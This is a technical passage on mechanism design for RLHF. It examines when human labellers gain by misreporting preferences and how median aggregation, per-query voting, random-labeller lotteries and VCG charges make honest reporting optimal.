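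Bester and Strausz (2001) show in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* that a weaker form of the principle holds with a single agent when the designer's commitment is imperfect. The designer can still use a direct mechanism in which honesty is optimal for the agent, but the agent may not report honestly every time. Sometimes the agent sends a false report that is equally good for them, which keeps the designer unsure of the agent's type. In labelling, this would mean that labellers deliberately add noise to the data even under the best available scheme.

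Less of the revelation principle holds with several agents. In *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, Evans and Reiche (2007) describe a counterexample from Bester and Strausz (2000) with two agents, only one of whom has private information. That agent has two types, but a mechanism with three messages achieves something that no mechanism with two messages can. Evans and Reiche show that payments agreed in advance restore the principle in this case, but not when both agents have private information, as labellers do.

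In the example, each agent has two types, and the designer picks whichever action looks best after reading the messages. Agent 1 sends an accurate message half the time and a vague third message the other half. The vague message leaves the designer unsure, so the designer chooses a compromise action. Agent 2 has a reason to be honest only because these compromises sometimes happen. The total payoff in this equilibrium is 13/8, and every equilibrium with two messages per agent yields less. A designer who could commit would instead promise to compromise half the time.

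Developers could publish their training rule, but they would find it hard to commit to it permanently, because they retrain models often and keep using comparisons after the original procedure has changed. They may collect a labeller's comparisons to fit a reward model, then reuse them in direct preference optimisation with other people's data and different weights.

Doval and Skreta offer a remedy for one agent who deals repeatedly with the same designer. The agent reports honestly to a device that keeps the report private. The device selects the outcome and gives the designer only a belief about the agent's type, which may reveal much less than the agent reported. The mechanism therefore also determines how much the designer learns. An outside organisation could apply the same idea by holding labellers' reports and giving the developer only a fitted reward model, but Doval and Skreta's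 theorem doesn't cover a crowd of labellers.

### When lying takes effort

The proof of the revelation principle also assumes that a false report costs nothing to make. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2021) works out when the principle holds without this assumption. Kephart's 2017 master's thesis of the same title illustrates the problem with a buyer who inspects crates of fresh, decent or rotten produce and wants all but the rotten ones. A sale is worth 20 to the seller, who can use dyes and scents to make a decent crate look fresh or a rotten one look decent for 10, or to make a rotten one look fresh for 30.

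Suppose a sale is worth 20 to the seller. If the buyer accepts every crate that looks fresh or decent, the seller will spend 10 to make a rotten crate look decent. If the buyer accepts only crates that look fresh, the seller will spend 10 to make each decent crate look fresh, but won't treat the rotten ones because that would cost 30. The buyer then gets exactly the right crates because the seller misrepresents the decent ones. No honest mechanism can do this, since it would have to accept crates that look decent, and the seller would then disguise rotten crates as decent.

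The principle fails here because passing from rotten to decent and then from decent to fresh costs 20 in total, while passing directly from rotten to fresh costs 30. When the designer can also use payments, Kephart shows that the principle holds if a direct lie never costs more than the same lie made in two steps. Where the principle fails, the designer also has to consider mechanisms that lead to dishonest reports. Deciding whether any of them achieves a given goal is in general NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in all large cases.

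A developer who selects labellers by a qualification test may face the buyer's problem. If careless workers can easily pass for competent ones but not for experts, and competent workers can pass for experts with some preparation, the developer may do best to require expert scores and let competent workers overstate their skill.

Kephart and Conitzer's general version also allows honest messages to be costly. This suits labelling, where an honest report requires reading both answers and a random click takes no effort. However, the general version has a stricter condition: for any two types A and B and any message x, A's cost of sending x plus B's cost of honesty must not exceed A's cost of imitating B plus B's cost of sending x. The more effort honest labelling takes, the harder this is to satisfy. Rawat similarly argues that the way a developer collects human feedback determines which preferences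 it reveals and how much honesty costs the people who provide it.

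## Taking the median of labellers' reward estimates

If a developer can't find out what labellers believe about one another, it can look for a rule under which those beliefs don't matter. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose one that needs neither payments nor a model of labellers' strategies. The developer estimates each labeller's reward weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and trains the model towards those medians.

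Their setting extends the two-labeller example to k labellers and d features. The developer shows each labeller n pairs of outputs, and the labeller chooses one output from each pair according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using either their true weights or false ones. Labellers care only about the trained model, and the developer wants to maximise their average utility from it.

### How one labeller can spoil the result

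In the two-labeller example, adding up reported rewards gave labellers a reason to exaggerate. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method that tries to make the least satisfied labeller as well off as possible, has the same weakness. Suppose the outputs are still a, with features (1/2, 1/2), and b, with features (3/4, 0), and labeller 1 still has weights (1, 0), but labeller 2 now has weights (1/2, 1/2). Output a is worth 1/2 to both labellers. Output b is worth 3/4 to labeller 1 but only 3/8 to labeller 2, so the method picks a. If labeller 1 instead reports weights of (1, −1), a appears to be worth nothing to them, and the method picks b.

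Under the summing method, a single lie can destroy almost all the achievable welfare. In a numerical version of the paper's proof, ten labellers each have a weight of 0.1 on the first of three features, and an eleventh has a weight of 1 on the second. Output a has features of about (1, 0, 0). Output b has features of about (0, 0.01, 1), and its third feature is very slightly larger than a's first. Honest reports give a total of about 1 for a and 0.01 for b. If the eleventh labeller instead reports a weight of 1 on the third feature, which nobody cares about, b wins narrowly. Total welfare then falls from about 1 to 0.01, while the liar gains only 0.01.

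The lie works only because the ten honest labellers have weak preferences, with a combined weight no larger than the weight the liar may report. If each honest labeller had a weight of 1, the same lie would fail.

### The limit from voting theory

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a limit on strategyproof methods, now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to voting rules that use rankings to choose a single winner without chance, and under which at least three alternatives can win. Any such rule either has a dictator, whose favourite among those alternatives always wins, or sometimes lets a voter get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

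Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem by turning a labelling method into a voting rule. They give each output its own feature, so a labeller's weights are the values of the outputs. They then convert each voter's ranking into weights, giving 1 to the favourite, slightly less than 1 to the second choice, and decreasing values close to 0 to the rest. The output the labelling method selects wins the vote. Because the weights preserve the order of the ranking, a strategyproof labelling method yields a strategyproof voting rule.

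That rule must have a dictator or at most two possible winners. Suppose labeller 1 is the dictator and ranks a first and b second, while everyone else ranks b first and a last. The method picks a, which is worth 1 to the dictator and nothing to the others, even though b is worth about 1 to each of the k labellers. If only two outputs can ever win, the labellers may all agree that both are nearly worthless. In the worst case, a strategyproof method therefore achieves at most 1/k of the optimal welfare, or 10% with ten labellers.

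Randomising the voting rule doesn't remove the limit. Gibbard later proved that a randomised strategyproof voting rule must be a lottery over rules that only one voter can influence and rules that only choose between two fixed alternatives. Suppose ten labellers each value a different favourite output at 1, the same second choice at nearly 1, and everything else at 0. Letting a randomly chosen labeller decide produces an output worth 1 in total, while the shared second choice is worth nearly 10.

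*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of the field, cites a warning by Dai and Fleisig against naively applying voting theorems to RLHF, where the model and its prompts change over time. The proof of the 1/k bound constructs an explicit link between voting theorems and RLHF, but it relies on every output having its own feature, so that a model can produce more of one feature only by producing less of another. The bound doesn't apply if the model can set each feature independently, which is the case the median method is designed for.

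### Why exaggeration does not move the median

Suppose outputs differ only in humour, which runs from −1 (solemn) to +1 (joking). Three labellers give humour weights of −0.2, −0.3 and +0.4. The sum is −0.1, so a developer who maximises total reward trains a solemn model. If the third labeller reports +0.6 instead, the sum rises to +0.1 and the developer trains a joking model. The third labeller's utility then rises from −0.4 to +0.4.

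The median of the honest weights is −0.2, and it stays there whether the third labeller reports +0.4, +0.6 or +600. That labeller can move the median only by reporting a number below −0.2, which makes the median more negative. The other two labellers already get the model they want. More generally, labellers whose weight has the same sign as the median have nothing to gain from misreporting, and the rest can only move the median further from what they want.

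With an even number of labellers, the developer has to use one of the two middle values rather than their average. If two labellers have weights of −0.2 and +0.1, the average is −0.05, and the second labeller could make it positive by reporting +0.3.

The same argument applies to each feature separately if the model can set the features independently. Honesty is then a dominant strategy for labellers who report their weights directly, and the developer doesn't have to simulate anyone's strategy.

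The disadvantage is that a majority with weak preferences can overrule a minority with strong ones. Suppose the feature is formatting that works well with screen readers. Two labellers slightly dislike it, with weights of −0.1 each, and a third, who is blind, has a weight of +0.9. The sum is +0.7, but the median is −0.1, so the developer trains the model to avoid this formatting. Total welfare is then −0.7, when it could have been +0.7.

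With an odd number of labellers, the median has the same sign as most of the weights, so the method in effect takes a majority vote on each feature. The result is the same whether the blind labeller reports +0.1 or +50, so the reports are as poor a guide to how much labellers care as they are in the two-output scheme that exaggerates for them.

### From clicks to medians

A developer who has only clicks must estimate the weights and allow for errors. The full method is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is here the set of weights that makes a labeller's recorded choices most probable. The method has five steps:

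1. Fit a separate set of weights to each labeller's n comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region of other weights that fit the comparisons almost as well. The region's size is proportional to √((d + log(k/δ))/n), where δ is the risk the developer accepts that a region misses the weights behind a labeller's clicks. The region is narrow in directions that the pairs tested well and wide in the others.
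3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median on each feature. Doing this for every possible choice gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each model that the developer could train by its lowest value under any of these medians.
5. Train the model with the highest score.

In the humour example, if each estimate could be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, the median lies between −0.3 and −0.1, and the developer trains a solemn model. If the estimates could be wrong by up to 0.25, the median lies between −0.45 and +0.05. A joking model is then worth −0.45 in its worst case, and a solemn model −0.05. The developer instead trains a model halfway between solemn and joking, which is worth 0 under every possible median.

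Estimation error again gives labellers a reason to lie. The first labeller, whose weight is −0.2, could click as if it were −0.3. The highest possible median would fall from +0.05 to −0.05, the developer would train a solemn model, and the first labeller would gain 0.2.

### How much data the guarantees require

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a limit on such gains. With probability at least 1 − δ, labeller i can gain no more than

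C × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

by answering from false weights, whatever the others do. Here C is a constant, and κᵢ is larger the less the pairs shown to labeller i reveal about the features of the models that the developer might train. Labellers can't change κᵢ by lying, because it depends on the pairs and not on the answers.

The developer has to consider every possible model when calculating κᵢ, because the other labellers' answers could lead to any of them. If the others are honest, only the model that results from honest answers matters, and the limit is usually tighter. The developer therefore needs less data to make honesty an approximate equilibrium than to make it approximately dominant.

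The limit falls slowly as labellers answer more questions. With 20 features and 500 comparisons per labeller, √(d/n) is 0.2, and reducing it to 0.02 takes 50,000 comparisons each. The constant C also grows roughly exponentially with the largest reward an output can have, because labellers who choose the same option almost every time reveal little about how strongly they prefer it. By the formula in the proof, if rewards can reach 5 rather than 1, the same guarantee takes nearly 900 times as many comparisons.

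The paper describes lies as false weights, but its proof compares honesty with any region of weights that a labeller's clicks could produce. The limit therefore appears to cover labellers whose clicks fit no reward function.

If labellers are honest, average welfare falls short of the optimum by an amount of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best model. The first term allows for the difference between the median and the mean, and it shrinks as the number of labellers grows. The second allows for estimation error, and it grows with the number of labellers because the proof adds up their errors. To halve both terms, the developer needs four times as many labellers, each answering 64 times as many comparisons.

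These figures may overestimate the data needed. With one feature, if each labeller's estimated weight is within 0.1 of their true weight, the median of the estimates is within 0.1 of the median of the true weights, however many labellers there are. But every method in this setting has a worst-case loss of at least order √(d/n).

The welfare bound also holds when labellers exaggerate. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a labeller's dominant strategies may inflate weights but never reverse their signs. Inflating a weight only makes an estimation error less likely to flip its sign. The developer therefore doesn't need to know which labellers exaggerate or by how much, information that a designer who simulates strategies needs but lacks.

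The results extend to tasks in which labellers compare whole sequences of actions. The paper includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how much labellers would gain from lying with real comparisons.

### Features that the model cannot set independently

The method avoids the 1/k bound by relying on the paper's hyperrectangle assumption. Each model the developer could train has an average value on each feature. Across all these models, the averages must fill a box, so that any value of one feature can occur with any value of the others. With 20 features, the box has just over a million corners, and the developer must be able to train a model for each corner.

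Without this assumption, labellers can benefit from lying even when they report their weights directly. Suppose the model can give a detailed answer or a short one, but not both, and the developer trains it towards whichever quality has the higher median weight.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on brevity | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | short |
| Labeller 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | detailed |
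| Labeller 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | detailed |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.4 | detailed |

If labeller 1 reports a weight of 0 on detail, the median for detail falls to 0.3, below the 0.4 for brevity, and the developer trains the model to give short answers. Labeller 1 gains 0.1 by overruling the other two, and total welfare falls from 1.7 to 1.2.

Adding the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model can give labellers a reason to exaggerate. The median method has no such penalty, so the model goes all the way to one end of a feature and only the sign of the median matters. With a penalty, the size of the median matters too. Suppose three labellers' weights on humour are −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9, the starting model is equally likely to joke or be solemn, and the penalty weight is 0.5. If the labellers are honest, the median is +0.1 and the trained model jokes 60% of the time. If the labeller with a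 weight of +0.1 reports +0.9, the median becomes +0.9 and the model jokes 97% of the time, which that labeller prefers.

The paper leaves for future work any rewards that aren't weighted sums of known features. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume weighted sums, but point out that the developer can represent more complicated preferences by adding features. For instance, describing a labeller who enjoys humour only in short answers requires a feature for humour combined with brevity. But a model can't set that feature independently of humour and brevity. Adding features to describe preferences more accurately therefore makes the box assumption less realistic.

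### Lopsided preferences and coalitions

Adding labellers brings the median closer to the mean only under certain conditions. The paper treats labellers' weights as independent draws from a distribution in which extreme values are rare. The distribution's mean and median must also be equal, as they are when it is symmetric. If two thirds of labellers have a weight of −0.1 and one third have +0.9, the mean is about +0.23 and the median is −0.1, however many labellers there are. So recruiting more people doesn't help the blind labeller if most of them slightly dislike the formatting.

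When weights follow a normal distribution, the developer needs only about 57% more labellers to estimate the population's mean weight as precisely with the median as with the average. But the population here is the one the labellers come from. Rawat warns that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors does not represent society's preferences, and using the median wouldn't change that.

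The guarantees also assume that each labeller acts alone. Suppose three labellers have weights of (+0.9, −0.1), (−0.1, +0.9) and (−0.1, −0.1) on two features. If all three report honestly, both medians are negative and the first two labellers each get −0.8. If the first two agree to report positive weights on both features, both medians become positive and each gets +0.8.

This bargain raises total welfare from −1.4 to +1.4 because it lets the first two labellers act on their strong preferences. If the third labeller had weights of −2 on both features, the same bargain would reduce total welfare from +2.4 to −2.4.

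Such agreements are hard to keep. The first labeller would do even better by secretly reporting the true weight of −0.1 on the second feature while the other kept the agreement. One person with several accounts can coordinate reports without relying on anyone else. In the humour example, the labeller with a weight of +0.4 could open two more accounts and move the median from −0.2 to +0.4. The developer therefore has to check that each set of answers comes from a different person.

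The method also gives labellers no reason to work carefully if they don't care about the trained model. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, treat effort and truthfulness as separate parts of an annotator's strategy. A hired labeller who clicks at random to save time gains nothing from the model, so the median method's guarantee doesn't cover them.

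### Other routes to honesty without payments

*The Alignment Game* (2025) studies two parties who repeatedly influence which outputs a model learns from. It proves that neither party can gain in the long run by misreporting its reward function, whatever the other reports. The theorem compares outcomes as retraining continues indefinitely, so it doesn't bound what labellers could gain by lying in a single round with limited data.

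Wojtowicz and colleagues take reported weights as given, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues start from noisy clicks, and ask which ways of combining the weights are strategyproof. They adapt a classical result to show that a mechanism is strategyproof exactly when it is equivalent to offering each participant a menu of possible models and choosing that participant's favourite. The menu may depend on the other participants' reports but not on the participant's own.

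The median fits this description. If the other two labellers have weights of −0.2 and −0.3 on humour, the third labeller's menu contains only the solemn model. If they have weights of −0.2 and +0.4, the menu contains both models, and the sign of the third labeller's weight decides between them. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that no one has found an explicit description of every strategyproof mechanism for participants who care about average outcomes, even for lotteries over a short list of alternatives. Developers therefore have no complete list of mechanisms to compare with the median.

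## Settling each query by a vote or by a randomly chosen labeller

The median method sets each feature separately, so it works only if the model can adjust every feature independently. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead settle each query separately, where a query is a prompt with two possible answers from which the model picks one. This keeps honesty optimal even when some features come only in fixed combinations.

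### The impact of a model

Suppose users send two kinds of query equally often. In the first, the model chooses between a joking answer with sources and a plain answer without them. In the second, only the plain answer has sources. If humour and sources each count as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the joking answer's features minus the plain answer's are (1, 1) in the first kind and (1, −1) in the second.

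A model's impact vector records how much more of each feature it delivers, on average, than it would by tossing a coin on every query:

ψ(θ) = E[α_z × (σ(α_z · θ) − 1/2)].

Here α_z is the difference in features between the two answers to query z, θ stands for the model's parameters, σ(α_z · θ) is the Bradley–Terry probability that the model picks the first answer, and E averages over the queries users send. If the model picks the joking answer 90% of the time in the first kind of query and 30% in the second, its impact is (0.1, 0.3), meaning that it delivers 0.1 more humour and 0.3 more sourcing per query than a coin toss would.

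A labeller's welfare, relative to the same coin toss, is the weighted sum of these two numbers. On each query, the labeller's gain is the value they put on the difference α_z times the model's extra probability of picking the first answer. The labeller's weights are the same on every query, so we can apply them to the average instead, which gives a welfare of θₙ · ψ(θ), where θₙ is labeller n's weights. A labeller with weights of 1 on humour and 0.1 on sources gains 0.13 from this model, while one with weights of −0.5 and 0.1 loses 0.02.

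Welfare is therefore linear in the impact, though not in the parameters. A lottery that deploys one of two models with equal probability gives every labeller the same expected welfare as a single model with the two models' average impact. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can always match that average or come as close to it as desired.

They also show that the possible impacts form a convex shape, and that each corner is the impact of a model that always makes the same choice on a given query. In the example, the shape is a diamond with corners at (1/2, 0), (0, 1/2), (−1/2, 0) and (0, −1/2). A model that always jokes gives sources only half the time, so the box assumption behind the median method fails here.

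### Why a fixed menu makes honesty optimal

Honest reports are optimal exactly when each labeller gets their favourite item from a menu set by the others' reports, a condition that the median satisfies. The proof is short. With the others' reports fixed, the labeller's menu is the list of every impact they could bring about with some report, and they can't change it. If an honest report always produces their favourite impact on the menu, no lie can do better. If an honest report sometimes produces another impact, the labeller can get their favourite by sending the report that leads to it, so the rule rewards lying.

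Adding up reported weights fails this test. Suppose labeller 1 has weights (1, 0.1) and labellers 2 and 3 each have (−0.5, 0.1). The weights on humour cancel and the weights on sources total 0.3, so the developer trains a model that always gives the sourced answer, which is worth 0.05 to labeller 1. Labeller 1's menu also includes a model that always jokes, which is worth 0.5 to them and which they can get by reporting a weight of 2 on humour instead of 1.

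*Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022), which studies the matching of applicants to institutions, recommends explaining rules to participants through their menus. An applicant's menu is the set of institutions they could get, given everyone else's reports. The organiser works out this menu first, then gives the applicant their favourite institution on it. An applicant can see from this description alone why lying doesn't help. A developer could explain a labelling rule in the same way.

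### One vote per query

In the first rule that Wojtowicz and colleagues derive, the developer uses each labeller's weights to work out which answer they prefer on each query, and counts that as their vote. A formula fixed in advance turns the votes into a probability for each answer. For example, it may follow the majority or require two thirds of the votes to depart from a default. An extra vote for an answer must never make that answer less likely, and a unanimous vote must decide the query.

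A labeller's vote on one query affects only that query's contribution to their welfare, and voting for their preferred answer never reduces that contribution. Reporting weights honestly produces the preferred vote on every query, so a labeller gains nothing by exaggerating. Labeller 1's votes, for example, are the same whether they report a weight of 1 or 200 on humour.

The idea has a precedent in voting theory. In *Voting by Committees*, Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) study rules by which voters choose a subset of several objects. Under voting by committees, each object has its own list of winning coalitions and passes if one of them supports it. They prove that these are the only strategyproof rules that can produce every subset, provided that voters' preferences are separable. This means that whether a voter wants one object never depends on which others pass.

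Labellers' preferences are separable because they are assumed to be weighted sums. Separability would fail for a labeller who accepts either British or American spelling but wants the model to use one throughout, because their best vote on one query would depend on the outcomes of the others.

### A labeller drawn at random

The second rule is a lottery, which economists call a random dictatorship. The developer gives each labeller a fixed probability, draws one labeller for each query and uses the answer that labeller prefers. This is the special case of voting in which an answer's probability of being chosen equals its weighted share of the votes.

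If the lottery picks a labeller, lying can only hurt them, and if it doesn't, their report has no effect. Labellers therefore don't need to know the probabilities or one another's preferences to see that they should report honestly. But the probabilities must not depend on the reports. If a developer made labellers who often agree with the majority more likely to be picked, labellers would have a reason to report the answer they expect from the majority instead of their own preference.

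If labellers could have any preferences over outcomes, the lottery would be the only strategyproof rule that always respects unanimous preferences. The restriction to weighted sums makes other rules, such as majority voting on each query, strategyproof as well.

A single model can reproduce the lottery through the randomness of its own answers, so the developer doesn't have to draw a labeller each time a user sends a query. In the example with three equally likely labellers, the model jokes a third of the time. When there are more queries than features, the model may not match the lottery on every query, but its average features are the same, so each labeller gets the same welfare as under the lottery.

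Neither rule accounts for how strongly people feel. In the earlier example, two labellers slightly dislike screen-reader formatting, with weights of −0.1 each, and the blind labeller has a weight of +0.9. A majority vote always rejects the formatting, which leaves total welfare 0.35 below that of a coin toss. The lottery uses the formatting a third of the time, which leaves welfare 0.12 below that of a coin toss. When the majority prefers the better answer, the lottery does worse than the vote because it still sometimes follows the minority.

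Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever the labellers' probabilities of being chosen, some preferences make the lottery's share of the best achievable welfare arbitrarily small. The humour example is a small version of their construction. Labeller 1 always votes for the joking answer and the other two always vote against it, so nobody's vote depends on sources. But the three weights on humour cancel, so total welfare depends only on sources. Always giving the sourced answer would yield a total of 0.15. The lottery gives the sourced answer half the time, for an expected total of zero, and majority voting also yields zero. The 1/k bound already rules out a good worst-case guarantee for any strategyproof method, and the lottery can't guarantee even that share. However, the loss is small if all the labellers have similar weights.

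### Pooled clicks as a lottery

Ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's clicks and ignores who made them, resembles this lottery. If 73 of 100 clicks on a query favour output A, a model that chooses by the fitted Bradley–Terry formula picks A 73% of the time. A developer who copied one of the 100 clicks at random would also have a 73% chance of picking A.

With many queries and few features, the model can't match the clicks on every query. But the fitting procedure stops improving only when the model's choices and the recorded clicks contain the same average amount of each feature. The model's impact is therefore

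ψ = E[(μ_z − 1/2) × α_z],

where μ_z is the share of clicks that went to the first answer on query z. This is exactly the impact of a lottery that answers each query by sampling a labeller and copying their click. The result requires the training queries to occur in the same proportions as the queries that users later send.

If labellers always click on the answer they prefer, copying a random click means following a random labeller's preference, so pooled RLHF is strategyproof. A labeller who supplies 5% of the clicks on a query decides it 5% of the time. These weights can differ from query to query, and honesty is still optimal. Developers therefore set each labeller's weight when they recruit labellers and allocate tasks, even if they have never thought about how to combine preferences.

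### When RLHF rewards lying

Labellers who answer with some randomness can gain by removing it. In the earlier two-labeller example, an honest labeller 1 picks output b over output a 56% of the time, and an honest labeller 2 picks b 38% of the time. If they supply equal numbers of clicks, the model picks b 47% of the time. If labeller 1 clicks on b every time, this rises to 69%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, when labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeller always gains by answering as if their preferences were stronger, however strong they already appear.

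This is consistent with the finding by Kleine Buening and colleagues that existing RLHF methods reward lying. Those methods also infer the strength of a preference from how consistently a person clicks. When clicks contain no randomness, they carry no information about strength, so labellers cannot overstate it.

If the developer asked labellers to click on the better answer, labeller 1 isn't lying by always clicking on b. But if the developer reads hesitation as a sign of weak preference, always clicking on b exaggerates labeller 1's preference.

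The revelation principle is easy to apply when the model copies click frequencies and the training queries match the queries in use, because always clicking on the preferred answer is then a dominant strategy. A designer can ask labellers for their weights and click on their preferred answers for them, without knowing anything about their beliefs. The resulting direct mechanism is the random-labeller rule.

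Real labelling is closer to the noiseless case when labellers have stronger preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who values one answer 5 more than another clicks on the worse one less than 1% of the time, but with a difference of 0.25 they do so 44% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues' bound on the distance between pooled RLHF and the lottery shrinks exponentially as each labeller's weakest preference on any query gets stronger, so a few queries on which labellers are nearly indifferent are enough to make the bound loose.

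Labellers can gain by lying even when their clicks are noiseless, if the developer uses the scores differently. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins. A model trained to give only the highest-scoring answer therefore follows a voting rule well known to reward misreporting.

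Suppose five labellers compare every pair among the answers a, b, c and d. Three rank them in that order, and two swap a and b. Answer a wins 13 of its 15 comparisons and b wins 12, so the model gives a. If one of b's two supporters falsely clicks on c and d whenever they appear against a, then a wins only 11 and the model gives b. The lie wouldn't help that labeller if the model instead picked a pair at random and chose between its two answers in proportion to the labellers' clicks. The lie would make the model choose a less often, c and d more often, and b as often as before. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that the Borda count has another weakness, since adding answers similar to existing ones can change the winner.

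The lottery also becomes harder to reproduce when there are more than two possible answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that pooled comparisons don't reveal how many people rank each answer first. For instance, half of one population might rank three answers a, b, c and the other half c, b, a, while a second population is split equally between b, a, c and c, a, b. Both populations are evenly divided on every pair of answers, but a random labeller would choose a or c in the first and b or c in the second. A developer who wants a lottery over open-ended answers therefore has to know which comparisons came from the same person.

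Kim and colleagues propose a method that uses pooled comparisons but aims for a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness. A group can lie to make its favourite answer more likely, but only up to a limit that rises with the group's true share of the population.

### What the lottery costs on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate the loss from using the lottery on four sets of human choices. In one, people choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In another, 19 people involved with the charity 412 Food Rescue choose which recipient should get donated food. The third comes from Moral Machine, an online experiment with trolley problems. The fourth is the Community Alignment dataset of preferences between language-model responses, from which they use 2,387 annotators with at least 20 responses each.

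They fit a set of weights to each person's choices, treat these weights as the person's true preferences, and calculate how much less welfare an equal-probability lottery would produce than the best possible model.

| Dataset | Features | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 15 | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | 7 | 0.52 | 31.0% |
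| Moral Machine | 20 | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The margin is the difference between the shares of people who prefer each option. A margin of 0.66 corresponds to a split of 83% to 17%, so the lottery would follow the minority on about one kidney query in six. This reduces total welfare less than the split might suggest, because people's gains and losses largely cancel on the queries that divide them most, so both options give similar total welfare.

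The lottery loses more on the food data than on Community Alignment, even though the food programme's participants mostly agree on which features are good and differ in how much weight they give them. Community Alignment's annotators often also disagree about whether a feature is good or bad. Differences in weight can be enough to split a vote. Two people who both want food to go to poor and nearby recipients can still vote differently when one recipient is poorer and the other is closer.

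These losses assume that everybody reports honestly. The participants had no reason to lie under the lottery, so the data can't show how much welfare it would preserve by preventing lies. On choices left out of the fitting, the estimated weights predict 88% of kidney decisions but only 60% of Moral Machine decisions, where guessing would get 50%. So some of the apparent disagreement in Moral Machine may be estimation error.

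The kidney data also show that people's answers are noisy. When participants saw the same pair of patients again, they answered inconsistently 6.9% of the time.

When people's choices had little randomness (high choice precision), the lottery spread welfare more evenly than pooled RLHF or the welfare-maximising model on all four datasets. Some Community Alignment annotators still did worse under all three methods than they would have under a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a rule that maximises total welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen floor. But that rule relies on how strong people say their preferences are, so they can again gain by exaggerating.

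### Fixed features and matching queries

The guarantees assume that preferences are weighted sums of features that training doesn't change. They hold exactly if the developer freezes the model's internal representation of text and trains only a linear layer on top of it. If training also changes the representation, or if the features miss something that labellers care about, the guarantees hold only approximately.

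Wojtowicz and colleagues test the first part of this assumption by adding the square of each feature, so that an increase in a feature can matter less when its value is already high. This clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation. If preferences really had this curved form, choosing the welfare-maximising model as if they were linear would reduce welfare by 1.1% for kidney allocation and by at most 4.0% on any of the four datasets.

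Matching the training queries to actual use is harder. Suppose labellers only compare joking answers that cite sources with plain answers that don't, but users' queries offer answers that differ only in humour. A labeller who dislikes sources more than they like jokes would honestly click on the plain answer. Because jokes and sources always appear together in training, the fitted model can't separate their effects and may learn to avoid jokes. The labeller would then have done better to click on the joking answer.

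Developers sometimes have good reason to use unrepresentative pairs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, found that language models' default responses are too alike to reveal how people's preferences differ. The dataset therefore uses candidate responses that were deliberately generated to differ from one another. Such pairs help estimate each person's weights, but if the developer pools the clicks, their effect may differ from that of a lottery on the queries users send. A developer who keeps each person's answers separate can estimate weights from the unrepresentative pairs and then hold the vote or lottery on ordinary queries. Honesty is then optimal only to the extent that the estimated weights correctly predict each labeller's votes.

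## Charging groups for their influence on a shared model

Medians, votes and lotteries keep labellers honest by ignoring how strongly they feel. If labellers can pay, a developer can take strength of feeling into account without rewarding exaggeration. The developer charges each labeller for the loss that their influence causes everyone else.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply this idea to groups that share a model, such as the departments of a company or hospitals in one city with different specialities. These groups want slightly different things, but a separate model for each would cost too much, so they share one and split the cost of training it. Each group i reports a reward model and its number of members, wᵢ. The provider then trains the model θ that maximises

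w₁v₁(θ) + … + wₙvₙ(θ) − D(θ),

where vᵢ(θ) is the average reward that a member of group i gets from the model's responses and D(θ) is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rewards can't be negative, and the provider rescales each group's rewards so that its favourite response scores 1. In another version, each group's scores add up to 1.

### Why groups exaggerate when influence is free

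Suppose a model can give two responses, A and B, and starts out giving each half the time. Group 1 scores A at 1 and B at 0.5, and group 2 scores them the other way round. Each group has one member, and the penalty weight is 0.5. If both groups report honestly, the totals tie, training leaves the model unchanged, and each group gets a value of 0.75. If group 1 instead reports 0 for B, the trained model gives A 73% of the time. Group 1's value rises to 0.87 and group 2's falls to 0.63.

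Sun and colleagues prove that, without charges, some lie of this kind benefits a group whatever the other groups report. This holds for any group that prefers some responses to others and scores even its least favourite above 0, provided that the trained model still produces every response with nonzero probability.

A group that already scores its least favourite response at 0 can't lower it further, but it can usually gain by misreporting its scores for the responses in between. With the usual penalty and favourites fixed at 1, the condition in the proof means that the group gains by slightly overstating its score for any in-between response it likes better than the trained model's average output, or by slightly understating its score for any it likes less. Groups can also claim to have more members than they do.

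### The charge and the proof

The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the remedy between 1961 and 1973. Let O(θ) be the part of the provider's objective that doesn't come from group i, which is the other groups' reported value minus the penalty. The provider works out θ₋ᵢ, the model it would have trained without group i, and charges group i

pᵢ = O(θ₋ᵢ) − O(θ).

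This Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) charge equals the loss that group i's participation causes the other groups. The second-price auction is a special case, since the winner pays an amount equal to the runner-up's loss.

After the charge, group i is left with

wᵢvᵢ(θ) + O(θ) − O(θ₋ᵢ).

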